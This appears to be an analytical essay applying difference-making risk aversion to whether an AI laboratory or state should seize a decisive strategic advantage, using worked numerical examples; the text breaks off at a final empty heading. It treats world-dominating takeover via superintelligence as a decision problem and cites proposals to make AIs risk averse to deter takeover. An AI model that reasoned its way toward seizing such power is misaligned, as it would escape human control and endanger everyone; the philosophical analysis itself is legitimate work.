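# Difference-making risk aversion and the choice to seize a decisive AI advantage

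## What does it mean to be risk averse about the difference one makes?

Difference-making risk aversion is a dislike of uncertainty about how much better or worse the world would be if one acted than if one did nothing. Between two actions that make the same difference on average, a person with this attitude takes the one whose difference varies less.

*On the desire to make a difference* (2022), by Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gave the attitude its name. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Philosophical Studies* (Greaves et al., 2024). Many charitable donors say they want to make a difference and then avoid risk in how much difference they make, though the four acknowledge that their evidence for "many" is anecdotal. The paper claims that this caution conflicts with pure benevolence, which it defines as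 preferring one thing to another exactly when the first is better.

The same attitude is relevant to a choice that an AI laboratory or a state could face. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The lead need not start out large. In Bostrom's example, two projects are advancing from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one is six months ahead. The first nine months of progress are slow, and the last three are fast because the AI system by then does most of the work of improving itself. The leader therefore finishes when the follower is still three months away from the fast stage, and can use the gap to shut down its rivals.

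An actor in the leader's position must either seize, meaning pursue a decisive strategic advantage when it seems within reach, or abstain, meaning decline to pursue it. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a loose precedent. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for threatening or launching a strike to preserve it. In the Baruch plan of 1946, the American government instead offered to hand the monopoly to an international agency. Stalin refused, and an arms race followed. Nobody in 1946 could have known how good the future would be under either course, and a leading AI developer would be no better able to know. It might seize power and use it badly, or abstain and see someone worse seize power instead.

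Greaves and her co-authors do not discuss this choice, and no published work seems to apply their analysis to it, so the discussion below applies the general theory directly. The numerical examples are invented to show how the rules work, except where the text names a source, and none of them is an estimate.

### Outcomes, defaults and differences

Decision theorists separate what the actor controls from what it does not. A state of nature is one complete way the facts outside the actor's control might be. ("State" on its own always means a country.) An option and a state of nature together determine an outcome, and the value of an outcome is how good the world would be if it happened. The actor knows its options and assigns a probability to each state of nature, but it must choose before learning which one is the case.

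An option makes a difference relative to a default, the option that counts as doing nothing. In a given state of nature, that difference is the value of the outcome if the actor takes the option minus its value under the default. Suppose that abstaining is the default, and consider two states of nature. In the first, the rivals would govern advanced AI well, and the world is worth 60 if the actor abstains and 40 if it seizes the advantage, so seizing makes a difference of −20. In the second, the rivals would govern badly, and the world is worth 20 if the actor abstains and 70 if it seizes, so seizing makes a difference of +50. Abstaining makes a difference of zero in both states because it is the default.

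Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that some option counts as "doing nothing". They add that if none does, this counts against any preference that depends on there being one. Whether abstaining counts as doing nothing while rivals are also building is debatable.

This way of counting ignores who does the deed. In one of the paper's examples, a child is drowning, there is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed than Jacinta. Jacinta jumps in first because she wants the rescue to be hers. Her direct causal contribution is large, but she has made the outcome worse than if she had let Abdullah go. A laboratory that wanted to build the first superintelligence mainly to be the one that built it would be making the same mistake. Difference-making risk aversion, in the sense that matters here, does not involve that mistake.

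Even on the better way of counting, someone can make a bigger difference in a worse world. Another character in the paper, Jon, hears of a landslide. If it is severe, his help will save 6 people and 14 will still die; if it is mild, his help will save 2 and 1 will still die. Someone who always preferred to make the larger difference would have to hope for the severe landslide. That hope is ugly, but it does no harm in practice, because Jon cannot choose how severe the landslide is and ought to help either way.

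For an actor who cares only about averages, measuring from a default doesn't change the ranking of options either. The average difference an option makes equals the average value of its outcome minus the average value of the default, which is the same for every option. Measuring from a default can change the ranking if the actor also cares about spread.

### Putting a number on risk aversion

A mean-preserving spread makes a gamble more variable without changing its average. Someone is risk averse about a quantity if they would rather avoid every mean-preserving spread in it. In a talk on the paper *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves gives the example that most people would rather have $100 for certain than toss a fair coin for $200 or nothing, though both are worth $100 on average.

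The definition leaves open what the quantity is. A government that would not stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much is risk averse about territory. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that people seldom attempt a global takeover in good part because they dislike gambling with what they own, and recommends that AI companies consider making their systems averse in the same way. Difference-making risk aversion concerns how much good or harm the actor would do, rather than what it would end up owning, so an actor with no interest in resources could have it.

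To compare gambles one needs a definite rule, and the one used throughout is a rank-weighted score. Line up the possible results from worst to best and call them x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Then

score = x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)(x₃ − x₂) + …

where p₂ is the chance of getting at least x₂, p₃ the chance of getting at least x₃, and so on. In words: start with the worst result, which the actor is sure to get at least, then add each step up to a better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting that far. If r(p) were simply p, the score would be the ordinary average. Here r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight on every step that is not certain.

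With r(p) = p², a certain 10 scores 10. An even chance of 0 or 20 also averages 10, but the step up from 0 to 20 has a probability of one half and so a weight of one quarter, which gives a score of 0 + 20 × 0.25 = 5. An even chance of 5 or 15 scores 5 + 10 × 0.25 = 7.5. Among gambles with the same average, more spread means a lower score. Any r that curves upward as p² does would have this effect, and squaring is just a convenient choice. An actor with a milder curve would give up less of the average for safety. The philosopher Lara Buchak is the best-known defender of such rank-dependent rules.

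The main alternative leaves the probabilities unchanged and has the actor maximise the average of a concave utility function, on which each further unit of the quantity adds less than the one before. Greaves and colleagues use the square root as their example. A certain 10 then has a utility of about 3.16, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has an average utility of about 2.24, so the actor again prefers the certain 10. On the utility model, the actor is cautious because the second ten units are worth less than the first ten. On the rank-weighted model, the second ten are worth just as much, but the actor discounts them because they might not come. The square root has no real value for a negative difference, so applying the utility model to a choice that could make the world worse requires a different concave function. The problems that Greaves and colleagues find arise on both models.

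### Two donors

An actor can apply the rank-weighted score to the difference it makes or to the value of the world as a whole. Applying it to the world's value expresses overall-value risk aversion, an aversion to spread in how good the world turns out, which Greaves and her co-authors call axiological risk aversion. They use a pair of charity cases to distinguish this attitude from risk aversion about the difference one makes.

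Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which runs deworming programmes. He thinks that bednets do slightly more good per dollar on average, but that each programme has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run. To do the most good on average, he should give everything to bednets. Many people would split the money and say that this is less risky. If the two programmes succeed or fail independently, splitting lowers the chance that his donation does no good from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

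Suppose $1,000 does 22 units of good if bednets work and 20 if deworming works, and half the money does half the good. Giving everything to bednets has an even chance of doing 0 or 22 units of good, which averages 11 and scores 5.5. Splitting the money does 0, 10, 11 or 21 units, each with a chance of one quarter. This averages 10.5, but its score is higher, at 10 × (3/4)² + 1 × (1/2)² + 10 × (1/4)² = 6.5. A donor who is risk averse about the difference he makes therefore splits the money.

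Now suppose Mustafa is instead risk averse, to the same degree, about how good the world turns out. What other people have done with their money then matters. Suppose a neighbour has already given $1,000 to deworming. If Mustafa gives everything to bednets, the two gifts together do 0, 20, 22 or 42 units of good with equal chances, and the score is 13. If he splits his money evenly, deworming gets $1,500 in total and bednets get $500. The possible totals are then 0, 11, 30 and 41, and the score is 11.625. So he should give everything to bednets rather than split it, because that balances the neighbour's gift to deworming.

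The neighbour's gift played no part in the first calculation because it is there whether Mustafa gives or not, so subtracting the default removes it. Real donors give alongside thousands of others. Where many people already fund both programmes, one more $1,000 hardly changes the spread in the total, and someone who cares only about that spread has little reason to hedge. If the world under the default were worth the same in every state of nature, the two attitudes would rank the options the same way, because each difference would be the value of the world minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every result doesn't change the order of the scores. The rankings can differ only when the actor is unsure how good the world would be under the default.

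The second case is more extreme. Evie, who also has $1,000, accepts that preventing human extinction is so valuable that spending on it does the most good on average. But the chance that her money prevents extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, while a global health charity would very probably do a modest amount of good with it. Again, many people choose the health charity and cite risk. With r(p) = p², the rule would lead them to the same choice, because it gives a chance of 10⁻²⁴ a weight of 10⁻⁴⁸. Survival would have to be worth more than 10⁴⁹ units to score higher than a guaranteed 10 units, compared with more than 10²⁵ units to do more good on average.

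An example with larger probabilities shows more easily how this differs from risk aversion about overall value. Suppose the world is worth 0 if humanity goes extinct and 100 if it does not, and the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. One project would cut that chance to 9 per cent. Another would add half a unit of health benefits in every state of nature. The extinction project has a 1 per cent chance of making a difference of 100 and otherwise makes none, so its average difference is 1 but its score is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The health project scores much higher, at 0.5. If we instead score the overall value of the world, doing nothing scores 100 × 0.9² = 81, the health project 81.5 and the extinction project 82.81. Extinction is the worst outcome here, so an actor who puts extra weight on bad worlds has more reason to prevent it than one who goes by averages.

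That last result depends on the example. Greaves and colleagues say that overall-value risk aversion might well strengthen the case for mitigating catastrophes, but that in general it can also weaken it. For instance, if survival could lead to a future worse than extinction, preventing extinction would also raise the chance of the worst result. They claim more firmly that overall-value risk aversion does not supply the argument people actually give. Someone who says "My money would almost certainly achieve nothing" is talking about the difference their own gift makes. So are donors who say that they ignore tiny probabilities, since the tiny probability in Evie's case is the probability that her gift matters, while the probability of extinction may be quite large.

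The two cases show that anyone who defends splitting the gift, or choosing health, on grounds of risk must mean risk in their own contribution. They do not prove that difference-making risk aversion is what motivates people who make these choices. Some do not believe that projects to prevent extinction do more good on average, and others may feel that compassion or justice makes a stronger demand on behalf of the sick. Greaves and her co-authors allow for both possibilities.

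### When one option is plainly better

People disagree about how much risk aversion is reasonable, but in some comparisons the degree of risk aversion should make no difference. Decision theorists identify these comparisons using two notions of dominance. The table shows the value of the world under three options for each outcome of a fair coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 10 |
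| Q | 21 | 10 |
| R | 10 | 21 |

One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of nature and better in some state with positive probability. Q statewise dominates P because the two are equal on tails and Q is better on heads. R does not statewise dominate P, because R is worse by 10 on heads.

Stochastic dominance depends only on the chances of each outcome. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance for some level. R and P are both certain to reach 10, and both have a one-half chance of reaching 20. But R also has a one-half chance of reaching 21, which P never does, so R stochastically dominates P. Greaves describes two simple ways to turn a gamble into one that stochastically dominates it. If the original gamble gives 0, 5 or 10 with equal chances, we can either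 raise the 5 a little or move some probability from the 0 to the 5.

Someone who cares only how good the world turns out should follow stochastic dominance and prefer R to P, even though P would be better if the coin landed heads. R is just Q with the faces of the coin exchanged, and such a person has no reason to mind which face goes with the better result. They should therefore value R and Q equally, and Q is outright better than P. This preference is compatible with risk aversion about the value of the world, since the rank-weighted score is 12.5 for P and 12.75 for both Q and R.

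An actor who is risk averse about its own difference will also respect statewise dominance when it is choosing alone, since subtracting the same default from two options cannot change which is better in any state. But if the default is worth more when the coin lands heads than when it lands tails, swapping an option's outcomes on heads and tails changes the differences it makes. Such an actor can therefore prefer an option that is stochastically dominated in the goodness of the world.

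## Why does this attitude favour abstaining, and when does ordinary risk aversion disagree?

If abstaining is the default, it makes a difference of zero in every state of nature, so it scores zero. An actor who is risk averse about the difference it makes will therefore seize only if seizing scores above zero. Because spread in the possible differences lowers the score, the average difference from seizing must be positive and large enough to offset that reduction.

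### How large the margin is

Suppose that seizing improves the world by G with probability p and otherwise makes it worse by L. The average difference is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L/(G + L).

For the rank-weighted score, start from the worst result, −L. There is one step up, of size G + L, and the actor reaches it with probability p, so the score is −L + p²(G + L). This is positive when

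p > √(L/(G + L)).

The rank-weighted threshold is always the higher of the two, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself. If the gain and the loss are equal, an actor that goes by the average outcome seizes the advantage when its chance of success is above 50 per cent, while one that is risk averse about the difference it makes seizes it only above 71 per cent.

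| Size of the gain | Chance of success needed, by averages | Chance of success needed, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the loss | 75% | 87% |
| Equal to the loss | 50% | 71% |
| 3 times the loss | 25% | 50% |
| 9 times the loss | 10% | 32% |
| 99 times the loss | 1% | 10% |

Compared with maximizing expected value, the rule raises the required chance of success by the largest factor for long shots. When the gain is 99 times the loss, the required chance is 10% rather than 1%. Because these thresholds depend only on the ratio of gain to loss, an actor following the rule would be no more or less willing to seize the advantage if advanced AI made both gains and losses a thousand times larger.

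The score also equals the average minus p(1 − p)(G + L). This deduction is largest when success and failure are equally likely, at which point it is a quarter of the distance between the best and worst results. If G and L are both 50 and p is 0.6, seizing improves the world by 10 on average, but the deduction is 24, so the score is −14.

The rule does not always favour abstaining. In the earlier example of rivals who might govern well or badly, seizing made a difference of −20 if they would govern well and +50 if they would govern badly. Judged by the average difference, the actor should seize if the chance that they would govern badly is above 29 per cent. With r(p) = p², the threshold rises to 53 per cent, so the actor abstains at even odds, where the score is −2.5, and seizes at 60 per cent, where it is 5.2.

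The threshold also falls as L shrinks. If an actor is convinced that its rivals would bring about the worst possible future, then in its view seizing cannot make things worse, so L is zero and any chance of improvement is enough. The rule therefore restrains only actors who accept that the future might go well if they abstain, and a laboratory that thinks very badly of its rivals may not accept this.

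### The same choice under three rules

Suppose the future is worth either 100 or 0. The probability that it is worth 100 is 0.1 if the actor abstains and 0.3 if the actor seizes the advantage. Whether the future would go well under one choice is independent of whether it would go well under the other, so there are four states of nature.

| Probability | Value if the actor abstains | Value if it seizes | Difference made by seizing |
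|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of the future is 10 if the actor abstains and 30 if it seizes, so an actor that maximizes expected value seizes. An actor that is risk averse about overall value also seizes, because abstaining scores 100 × 0.1² = 1 and seizing scores 100 × 0.3² = 9. A different degree of risk aversion about overall value would not change this, since seizing triples the chance of the only good outcome and so stochastically dominates abstaining.

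If the actor is risk averse about its difference, the worst result is −100. It has a 0.93 chance of getting at least 0 and a 0.27 chance of getting +100, so the score is

−100 + 100 × 0.93² + 100 × 0.27² = −100 + 86.49 + 7.29 = −6.22.

This is below zero, so the actor abstains, although seizing would improve the world by 20 on average.

In the ordinary average, the 7 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm subtracts 7, and the 27 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good adds 27. The rank-weighted score gives the harm nearly twice as much weight, so it subtracts 13.51, and gives the good about a quarter as much, so it adds only 7.29.

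The harm in this case is the loss of a future that would have been worth 100, which leaves the world at 0. In overall value, this outcome is no worse than the 63 per cent of cases in which the future is worth 0 whatever the actor does, but it is the worst possible outcome when measured by the difference the actor makes, because the actor has reduced the future's value by 100.

The two attitudes lead to different choices over a wide range. An actor who is risk averse about overall value seizes the advantage as soon as its own chance of producing a good future exceeds the default's 10 per cent. An actor who is equally risk averse about the difference it makes abstains until its own chance reaches about 38 per cent.

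### When approval on one measure guarantees approval on the other

Here, scoring differences made the actor more cautious than scoring overall value did. The opposite disagreement would be a seizure that scores well on differences and badly on overall value. On the rank-weighted model this cannot happen, provided the actor uses the same convex r for both. (A convex r is one that curves upward, as p² does.)

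With r(p) = p², the score of any gamble is the average of the lower of two independent draws from it, which makes the proof short. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The average value is 4, but squaring the chance of getting each value or better gives a score of 3.12. If the weather is drawn twice, independently, the average value of the worse trip is also 3.12. The figures match because the chance that both draws reach a given value is the square of the chance that one does.

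In each state of nature, the value of the world if the actor seizes is the default value plus the difference made. Draw two states of nature independently. Each total contains a default value at least as high as the lower of the two default values, and a difference at least as high as the lower of the two differences. The lower total is therefore at least as high as the lower default value plus the lower difference. Averaging over all pairs of draws gives

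score of the world if the actor seizes ≥ score of the default + score of the difference.

If the difference the seizure makes scores above zero, the world scores higher with the seizure than without it. So an actor who would seize while risk averse about the difference it makes would also seize if it were risk averse about overall value instead.

The converse fails, as in the three-rule case, where the left side of the inequality is 9 and the right side is 1 − 6.22 = −5.22. The gap is large because the harm occurs only where the default future would have been good. If the difference never falls as the default value rises, the two sides are equal.

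The result holds for every convex r. The general proof uses supermodularity, which means that for any two events, the weight on "at least one happens" plus the weight on "both happen" is at least the sum of the weights on each event. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) cites a theorem that implies that weights formed by applying a convex r to probabilities have this property. Alfonsi (2015), in *A simple proof for the convexity of the Choquet integral*, gives an elementary proof that with weights of the opposite kind, the score of a sum is at most the sum of the scores. Reversing the signs gives the inequality needed here. The economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1987 that an increasing convex r makes an actor averse to spread, as *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) reports, so the result covers the same functions that make the rule cautious.

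Convexity of r is also necessary for the inequality to hold for all gambles. This follows from reversing the signs in the matching condition for concave functions, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) state in *Distorted optimal transport*. They also note that experiments on human choice tend to suggest an r shaped like a reversed S, which gives extra weight to small chances of both very good and very bad results. Such an r is not convex throughout, so an actor who weighed probabilities this way could approve a seizure on differences and reject it on overall value. The inequality is also not guaranteed if the actor is more risk averse about overall value than about the difference it makes.

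Where the guarantee holds, difference-making risk aversion favours abstaining whenever either expected value or overall-value risk aversion does, and also in some cases where both favour seizing. The score of a difference is never higher than its average, so an actor who would seize when judging by differences would also seize when judging by expected value.

The two kinds of risk aversion agree everywhere only if r(p) = p. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) proves that, among rank-weighted rules, only the ordinary average is "additive consistent", meaning that adding the same independent random quantity to two options never reverses their order. The uncertain value of the default future is such a quantity if it is independent of the differences the actor could make.

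### Insurance, lotteries and tyranny

An actor who is risk averse about overall value will sometimes seize when both expected value and difference-making risk aversion favour abstaining. Suppose the default future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and seizing would make it worth 45 for certain. Seizing lowers the average from 50 to 45. It makes the future either 55 worse or 45 better than the default, which gives a difference-making score of −30. But it also insures against a bad future, which raises the overall-value score from 25 to 45, so the actor seizes.

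Buchak makes a related distinction between two ways of improving the far future. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of a terrible outcome, and her examples include the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. An "existential lottery" raises the chance of a wonderful outcome, as SpaceX's programme to colonise Mars might. She compares both with a programme that reliably does a little good, and assumes all three do the same amount of good on average. Someone who is risk averse about overall value ranks the insurance first, the reliable programme second and the lottery third.

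A larger version of her comparison can be scored on both measures. Suppose the default future is worth −100 with probability 0.2, 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.2. Its overall-value score is −32. Three possible seizures each improve the world by 10 on average. The first has a 10 per cent chance of turning a future worth −100 into one worth 0. The second has a 10 per cent chance of turning a future worth 0 into one worth 100. The third adds 10 in every state of nature.

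| Effect of seizing | Rise in the overall-value score | Score of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Averts a terrible future (10% chance) | 17 | 1 |
| Brings about a wonderful future (10% chance) | 5 | 1 |
| Adds 10 for certain | 10 | 10 |

All three seizures pass on both measures, as the general result requires, but the rankings differ. An actor who is risk averse about the difference it makes is indifferent between averting the terrible future and bringing about the wonderful one, because each is a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good. It much prefers doing 10 units of good for certain. An actor who is risk averse about overall value ranks averting the terrible future first. Buchak observes that caring about making the most difference amounts to assuming that the status quo has no uncertainty, and so nothing to insure against.

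Seizing a decisive advantage can create the disaster that the actor most wants to avoid, whether a laboratory describes its plan as insurance against a worse actor winning or as a lottery with a much better future as the prize. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a long future in which most people suffer without relief, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. He assumes that this future is as bad as a long happy future is good, and gives it a probability of one in ten million, compared with one in a hundred thousand for the happy future.

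In an expected-value calculation, the happy future in Pettigrew's model counts for 100 times as much as the miserable one. With r(p) = p², the miserable future gets a weight of about 2 in 10 million and the happy one 1 in 10 billion, so the miserable future counts for about 2,000 times as much. Pettigrew argues that a sufficiently risk-averse person who accepts these values should prefer human extinction to come sooner, because this would rule out the long miserable future. He expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject the values or the consequentialist ethics behind it, and takes no side. *Longtermism risk and extinction*, a commentary on his argument, adds that risk aversion affects how one should compare the possible outcomes of artificial general intelligence, and therefore which AI strategy to choose.

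When seizing carries a danger like this, overall-value risk aversion favours abstaining. Suppose the default future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 50, while seizing has a 0.7 probability of leading to a future worth 100 and a 0.3 probability of leading to a tyranny worth −100. The expected values are 25 for abstaining and 40 for seizing, but the overall-value scores are 12.5 and −2. Only expected value now favours seizing, because difference-making risk aversion must favour abstaining whenever overall-value risk aversion does.

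Whether an actor who is risk averse about overall value should seize a decisive advantage depends heavily on what would cause the worst futures. Its caution favours seizing if rivals would cause them, and abstaining if its own misuse of power would. Two laboratories with the same values and the same aversion to risk could reach opposite conclusions just because each trusts itself more than the other.

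### How concave utility can reverse the relation

On the rank-weighted model, a risk-averse agent who approves a seizure based on the difference it makes will also approve it based on overall value. A loss of 10 counts the same on this model whether the world is rich or poor. The guarantee may not hold on the utility model, where how much a loss matters can depend on how good the world already is.

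Suppose the default future is equally likely to be worth 10 or 100. Seizing would turn a future worth 10 into one worth 0, and a future worth 100 into one worth 140.

First take an actor that is risk averse about overall value, with utility √v, where v is the value of the world. It abstains, because its average utility is (√10 + √100)/2 ≈ 6.58 if it abstains and (√0 + √140)/2 ≈ 5.92 if it seizes.

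An actor can be risk averse about the difference it makes and still seize. Suppose its utility is another concave function, 1 − e^(−d/100), where d is the difference made. Abstaining has a utility of zero. Seizing makes a difference of −10 or +40, with utilities of about −0.105 and 0.330. The average is about 0.112, so this actor seizes.

The difference-making attitude now favours seizing, while the overall-value attitude favours abstaining. This combination is impossible in the rank-weighted model with a single convex r. With r(p) = p², for example, the same seizure scores 2.5 on differences and raises the overall-value score from 32.5 to 35, so both attitudes favour seizing.

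The reversal happens because the loss falls in the worse state. On the square-root scale, going from 10 to 0 reduces utility by about 3.16 units. To make up for that, seizing would have to raise the value in the other state from 100 to more than 173, but the value reaches only 140. Under difference-making risk aversion, a loss of 10 units of value has the same utility whether the world was worth 10 or 1,000.

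The example still works if both actors use the exponential curve, though the numbers have to change. Suppose the better result of seizing is 120 instead of 140. An actor who applies 1 − e^(−d/100) to the differences of −10 and +20 gets an average of about 0.038, so they seize. An actor who applies 1 − e^(−v/100) to the value of the world gets about 0.364 from abstaining and 0.349 from seizing, so they abstain. The two actors disagree whenever the better result of seizing is between roughly 111 and 130.

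On this model, the required chance of success also depends on the size of the stakes. With the exponential curve and equal gains and losses, an actor who is risk averse about the difference it makes needs a 52.5 per cent chance of success when 10 units are at stake and 73 per cent when 100 are. On the rank-weighted model, it needs 71 per cent in both cases.

WIT, a research team at Rethink Priorities, argues that someone who is risk averse about overall value should take more risks when the background is likely to be bad. A gambler who needs $1,000 by tomorrow to pay off a dangerous bookmaker should play safe if he has $950, but try a long shot if he has only $100. That reasoning relies on a threshold, below which a little more money hardly helps. A square-root utility function has no such threshold. Under it, a given loss lowers utility more when the world is worse off, so a bad default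 can make the actor more cautious. A laboratory that cites a bad default as a reason to gamble needs to say which kind of utility function it is assuming.

Buchak's theory allows an actor to combine the two models and be risk averse in both ways at once. The guarantee covers the pure rank-weighted case, in which every unit of good counts equally. If the actor also thinks additional units matter less, a proposed seizure that passes the test on differences could still fail the test on overall value, so the actor would have to check both.

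## How can the rule recommend a stochastically dominated option?

In the comparison of the three rules, the actor who was risk averse about its own difference abstained, even though seizing tripled the chance of the only good outcome. It therefore picked a stochastically dominated option. More generally, Greaves and colleagues use a single coin toss to prove that anyone with continuous preferences who dislikes every mean-preserving spread in the difference they make will choose a dominated option in some situation.

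### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and her co-authors call the case "Swap and sweeten". The actor can do nothing or take one of three options before a fair coin lands. The table shows the value of the world for each choice and coin result, where x is positive.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 |

C is A with the two outcomes swapped between heads and tails, and B is C with the better outcome improved by x. Whether one option stochastically dominates another depends on their chances of reaching each level of goodness.

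| Level of goodness | Chance of reaching it with A | Chance of reaching it with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 20 + x | 0 | 1/2 |

B does at least as well as A at every level and better at the last, so B stochastically dominates A however small x is. The difference each option makes is its value minus the value of doing nothing, which is 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
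|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 |
| B | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 0 | +20 |

A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. B adds nothing on heads, where the world would have been worth 10 anyway, and a lot on tails.

The proof starts by comparing A with C. A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while C makes a difference of 0 or 20 with equal chances, which also averages 10. C is therefore a mean-preserving spread of A in the difference made, and an actor who dislikes such spreads strictly prefers A. B is C improved by a small amount x. By continuity, a small enough change in the value of an outcome cannot overturn a strict preference, so for some positive x the actor still prefers A to B, even though B stochastically dominates A for every positive x.

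This argument doesn't use rank weights or utility functions, so it applies to both models of risk aversion. The model and the degree of aversion only determine how large x can get before the actor switches to B. (WIT's retelling of the case reverses this condition by having the actor prefer A when x is sufficiently large.) With r(p) = p², A scores 10 and B scores (20 + x)/4, so the actor prefers A until x reaches 20. At x = 19, it prefers an even chance of 10 or 20 to an even chance of 10 or 39.

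The square-root utility function gives the same threshold. A has a utility of √10 and B has an average utility of √(20 + x)/2, so the actor prefers A when 20 + x is below 40. The two models agree here because a chance p of gaining y, with no gain otherwise, has an average utility of p√y, which is also the utility of gaining p²y for certain.

The 2022 working paper by Greaves and colleagues gives the square-root condition as x < 2.5. This is wrong for the case as printed but right for the version Greaves uses in her talk on the paper, where B is also better by x on heads and so makes a difference of x or 20 + x. B's average utility is then (√x + √(20 + x))/2, which equals √10 when x = 2.5. With r(p) = p², the threshold for that version is 5. Below the threshold, the actor turns down an option whose worst and best outcomes are both better than those of the option it takes.

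### What the rule still respects

The same actor prefers B to C for every positive x, because B statewise dominates C and a lone actor following the rule still respects statewise dominance. Greaves and colleagues add that such an actor also respects stochastic dominance in the difference made. They do not think this answers their complaint, which is about the goodness of the world rather than the difference the actor makes.

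So when x is below 20, the actor ranks A above B and B above C. Someone who cares only about the goodness of the world would rank A and C equally. That indifference, together with statewise dominance, implies stochastic dominance whenever the states of nature are equally likely. If we sort each option's outcomes from worst to best, the dominating option is at least as good in every position and better in at least one. The actor who is risk averse about the difference it makes rejects this sorting, because moving an outcome to another state changes what that outcome is compared with.

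### The same violation in the choice to seize

Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 if the actor abstains, and equally likely to be worth 100 + x or 0 if the actor seizes the advantage. Suppose also that the outcomes under the two choices are independent. Then each of the four states of nature has a probability of one quarter.

| State of nature | Value if the actor abstains | Value if it seizes | Difference made by seizing |
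|---|---|---|---|
| Both futures would be good | 100 | 100 + x | +x |
| Only the default would be good | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Only the seized future would be good | 0 | 100 + x | 100 + x |
| Neither would be good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seizing stochastically dominates abstaining for every positive x, because it has the same chance of a good future and its good future is better. Someone who knew only the chances of each outcome would have no reason to abstain, however risk averse they were about the value of the world.

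For the difference made, the worst result is −100. The actor has a three-quarters chance of getting at least 0, a one-half chance of at least x, and a one-quarter chance of 100 + x. The score is

−100 + 100 × (3/4)² + x × (1/2)² + 100 × (1/4)² = −37.5 + x/4.

This is negative until x exceeds 150. At x = 140, abstaining gives an even chance of 100 or nothing and seizing gives an even chance of 240 or nothing. The actor abstains, although seizing would improve the world by 70 on average.

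When x = 0, seizing and abstaining offer exactly the same chances of the same outcomes, yet seizing scores −37.5. An actor following the rule would need to expect an extra 37.5 units of value from seizing in every state of nature before it would swap one 50% chance of a good future for another.

The utility model produces almost the same result. With the exponential curve used earlier, the actor abstains until x reaches about 158.

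When the only alternative to seizing is the default of abstaining, the rule can lead an actor to pass up a seizure that stochastically dominates abstaining, but not to carry out one that abstaining dominates. If abstaining dominated seizing, it would also be better on average. Seizing would then make a negative difference on average, so any risk-averse actor would turn it down.

An actor with several ways of seizing lacks this protection when it chooses among them. In the coin case, A and B could be two plans for using a decisive advantage, and doing nothing could be abstaining. Both plans score above zero, so the actor would seize. If x is below 20, it would choose the dominated plan.

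### When the two futures succeed or fail together

Independence is a strong assumption, because some of the facts that would determine whether the future goes well under a rival would also determine whether it goes well under the actor. Let c be the probability that both futures would be good. Each is still good with probability one half, so c can be anywhere from 0 to one half, and it is one quarter under independence.

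The chance that only the default would be good is now 1/2 − c, and so is the chance that only the seized future would be good. The actor has a chance of 1/2 + c of getting a difference of at least 0, a chance of one half of getting at least x, and a chance of 1/2 − c of getting 100 + x. The score becomes

−100 + 100(1/2 + c)² + x/4 + 100(1/2 − c)² = −50 + 200c² + x/4,

and the actor abstains until

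x = 200 − 800c².

| Chance that both futures would be good (c) | Chance that seizing ruins a good future | Value of x above which the actor seizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 192 |
| 0.25 (independent) | 25% | 150 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 72 |
| 0.45 | 5% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 |

In every row, abstaining gives an even chance of 100 or nothing, and seizing gives an even chance of 100 + x or nothing. Expected value and overall-value risk aversion favour seizing in all six rows for any positive x. The rows differ only in how outcomes are paired with states of nature, and this difference moves the threshold from 0 to 200.

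In the bottom row, the two futures always succeed or fail together, so seizing is never worse than abstaining in any state of nature. Seizing therefore statewise dominates abstaining, and the actor seizes for any positive x. In every other row, the actor abstains for some range of x even though seizing is stochastically dominant. That range is wide even when the two futures nearly always succeed or fail together. Near the bottom of the table, each percentage point of risk that seizing will ruin a good future raises the threshold by almost 8, even though seizing is equally likely to rescue a bad one.

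The right value of c depends on what the actor thinks could go wrong. If the main danger is that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI, the two futures would mostly succeed or fail together, so c would be close to one half and the threshold would be low. If the main danger is what the people in control would do with their power, a good outcome under one holder is much weaker evidence about the outcome under another. Then c would be nearer one quarter, and the actor could pass up a very large improvement.

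### Why a certain default removes the problem

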